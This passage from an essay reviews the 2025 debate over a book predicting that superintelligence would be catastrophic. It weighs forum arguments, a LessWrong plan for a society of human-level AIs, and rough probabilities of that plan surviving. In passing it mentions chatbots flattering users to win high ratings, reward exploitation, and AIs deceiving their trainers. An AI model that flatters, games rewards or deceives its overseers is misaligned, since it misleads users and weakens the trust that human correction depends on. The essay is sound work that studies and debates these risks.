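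These examples show that MIRI didn't discover the general idea, but not that Yudkowsky failed to predict its later forms. A chatbot that flatters people because they rate flattery highly is a mild case of what he had warned Shah about in 2021, so his prediction did come before the evidence. But Shah had listed a similar argument, and Barnett and his colleagues named flattery and reward exploitation among the most plausible future risks, so the prediction doesn't favour either side.

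Another Forum commenter rejected the demand for empirical evidence of dangers that would appear only in very capable systems. The commenter argued that if a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a future AI will do so, and that critics dismiss experimental demonstrations as artificial anyway. Like the earlier comparison with birds and aircraft, this argument shows only that something is possible. S.K. thought even a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build a superintelligence, which is a sensible position but a much weaker claim than the book's.

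### Does any plan work on paper?

Some of the 2025 debate about the book didn't depend on how current models behave. One LessWrong writer tested the book's central claim by trying to describe a plan that might succeed. In that plan, developers would build roughly human-level AIs, let them form a stable society that doesn't kill people, and commit never to build a more unified superintelligence.

A commenter thought the book offered three separate reasons to expect disaster:

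1. Nobody has an alignment plan that works even on paper.
2. If somebody had one, it would fail on the first critical try, as a new rocket engine usually does in its first full test despite careful work on every component.
3. People won't be careful. They will race, skip tests, and build whatever gives them the most power for the least money.

The writer's plan mostly addressed the first reason and partly addressed the second. The commenter guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky would reject one of the plan's steps, because they don't believe developers are already making their AIs reliably nice. They might add that a civilisation of AIs is very different from a single AI, and could build a misaligned superintelligence, as humans seem likely to do.

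The writer didn't claim that the plan worked on paper, and agreed that following it would be deeply irresponsible. But each step seemed fairly likely to hold, so the writer thought nobody should be more than 90% sure that the plan would fail for the first two reasons, and asked anyone who disagreed to name the step they thought would fail. This request is close to what Christiano wanted from Soares in 2022, and people can answer it without waiting for a superintelligence.

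A reader can accept the writer's conclusion and remain almost as pessimistic as the book. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of being sound on paper, a sound plan has a 40% chance of working the first time, and developers have a 20% chance of being careful enough to follow it. The plan then has a 20% chance of surviving the first two problems, but only a 4% chance of surviving all three. Whether developers are careful enough depends on politics and competition, which no alignment researcher can change by improving the plan. When Soares criticised research agendas in 2022, he mostly objected that they were unsound on paper. Someone who answers that objection deserves to hear whether the answer works before the critic moves on to whether developers would follow the plan.

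A second commenter had assumed that "current techniques" in the book included what AI companies currently plan to do, and asked how closely the writer's plan resembled the companies' plans. After reading the writer's plan, the commenter went from thinking the book's title was literally true to thinking it was basically reasonable but might not be literally true on every reading, and found this a much less comfortable position.

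The commenter who had separated the three reasons also expected superintelligence to come from something other than language models, and thought the new methods would be harder to align. If that is right, GPT-4's moral answers and Grok's praise of Hitler are both weak evidence about the systems that matter most. Barnett and his colleagues could fairly reply that the book's claim is about methods like today's, so its evidence should come from them.
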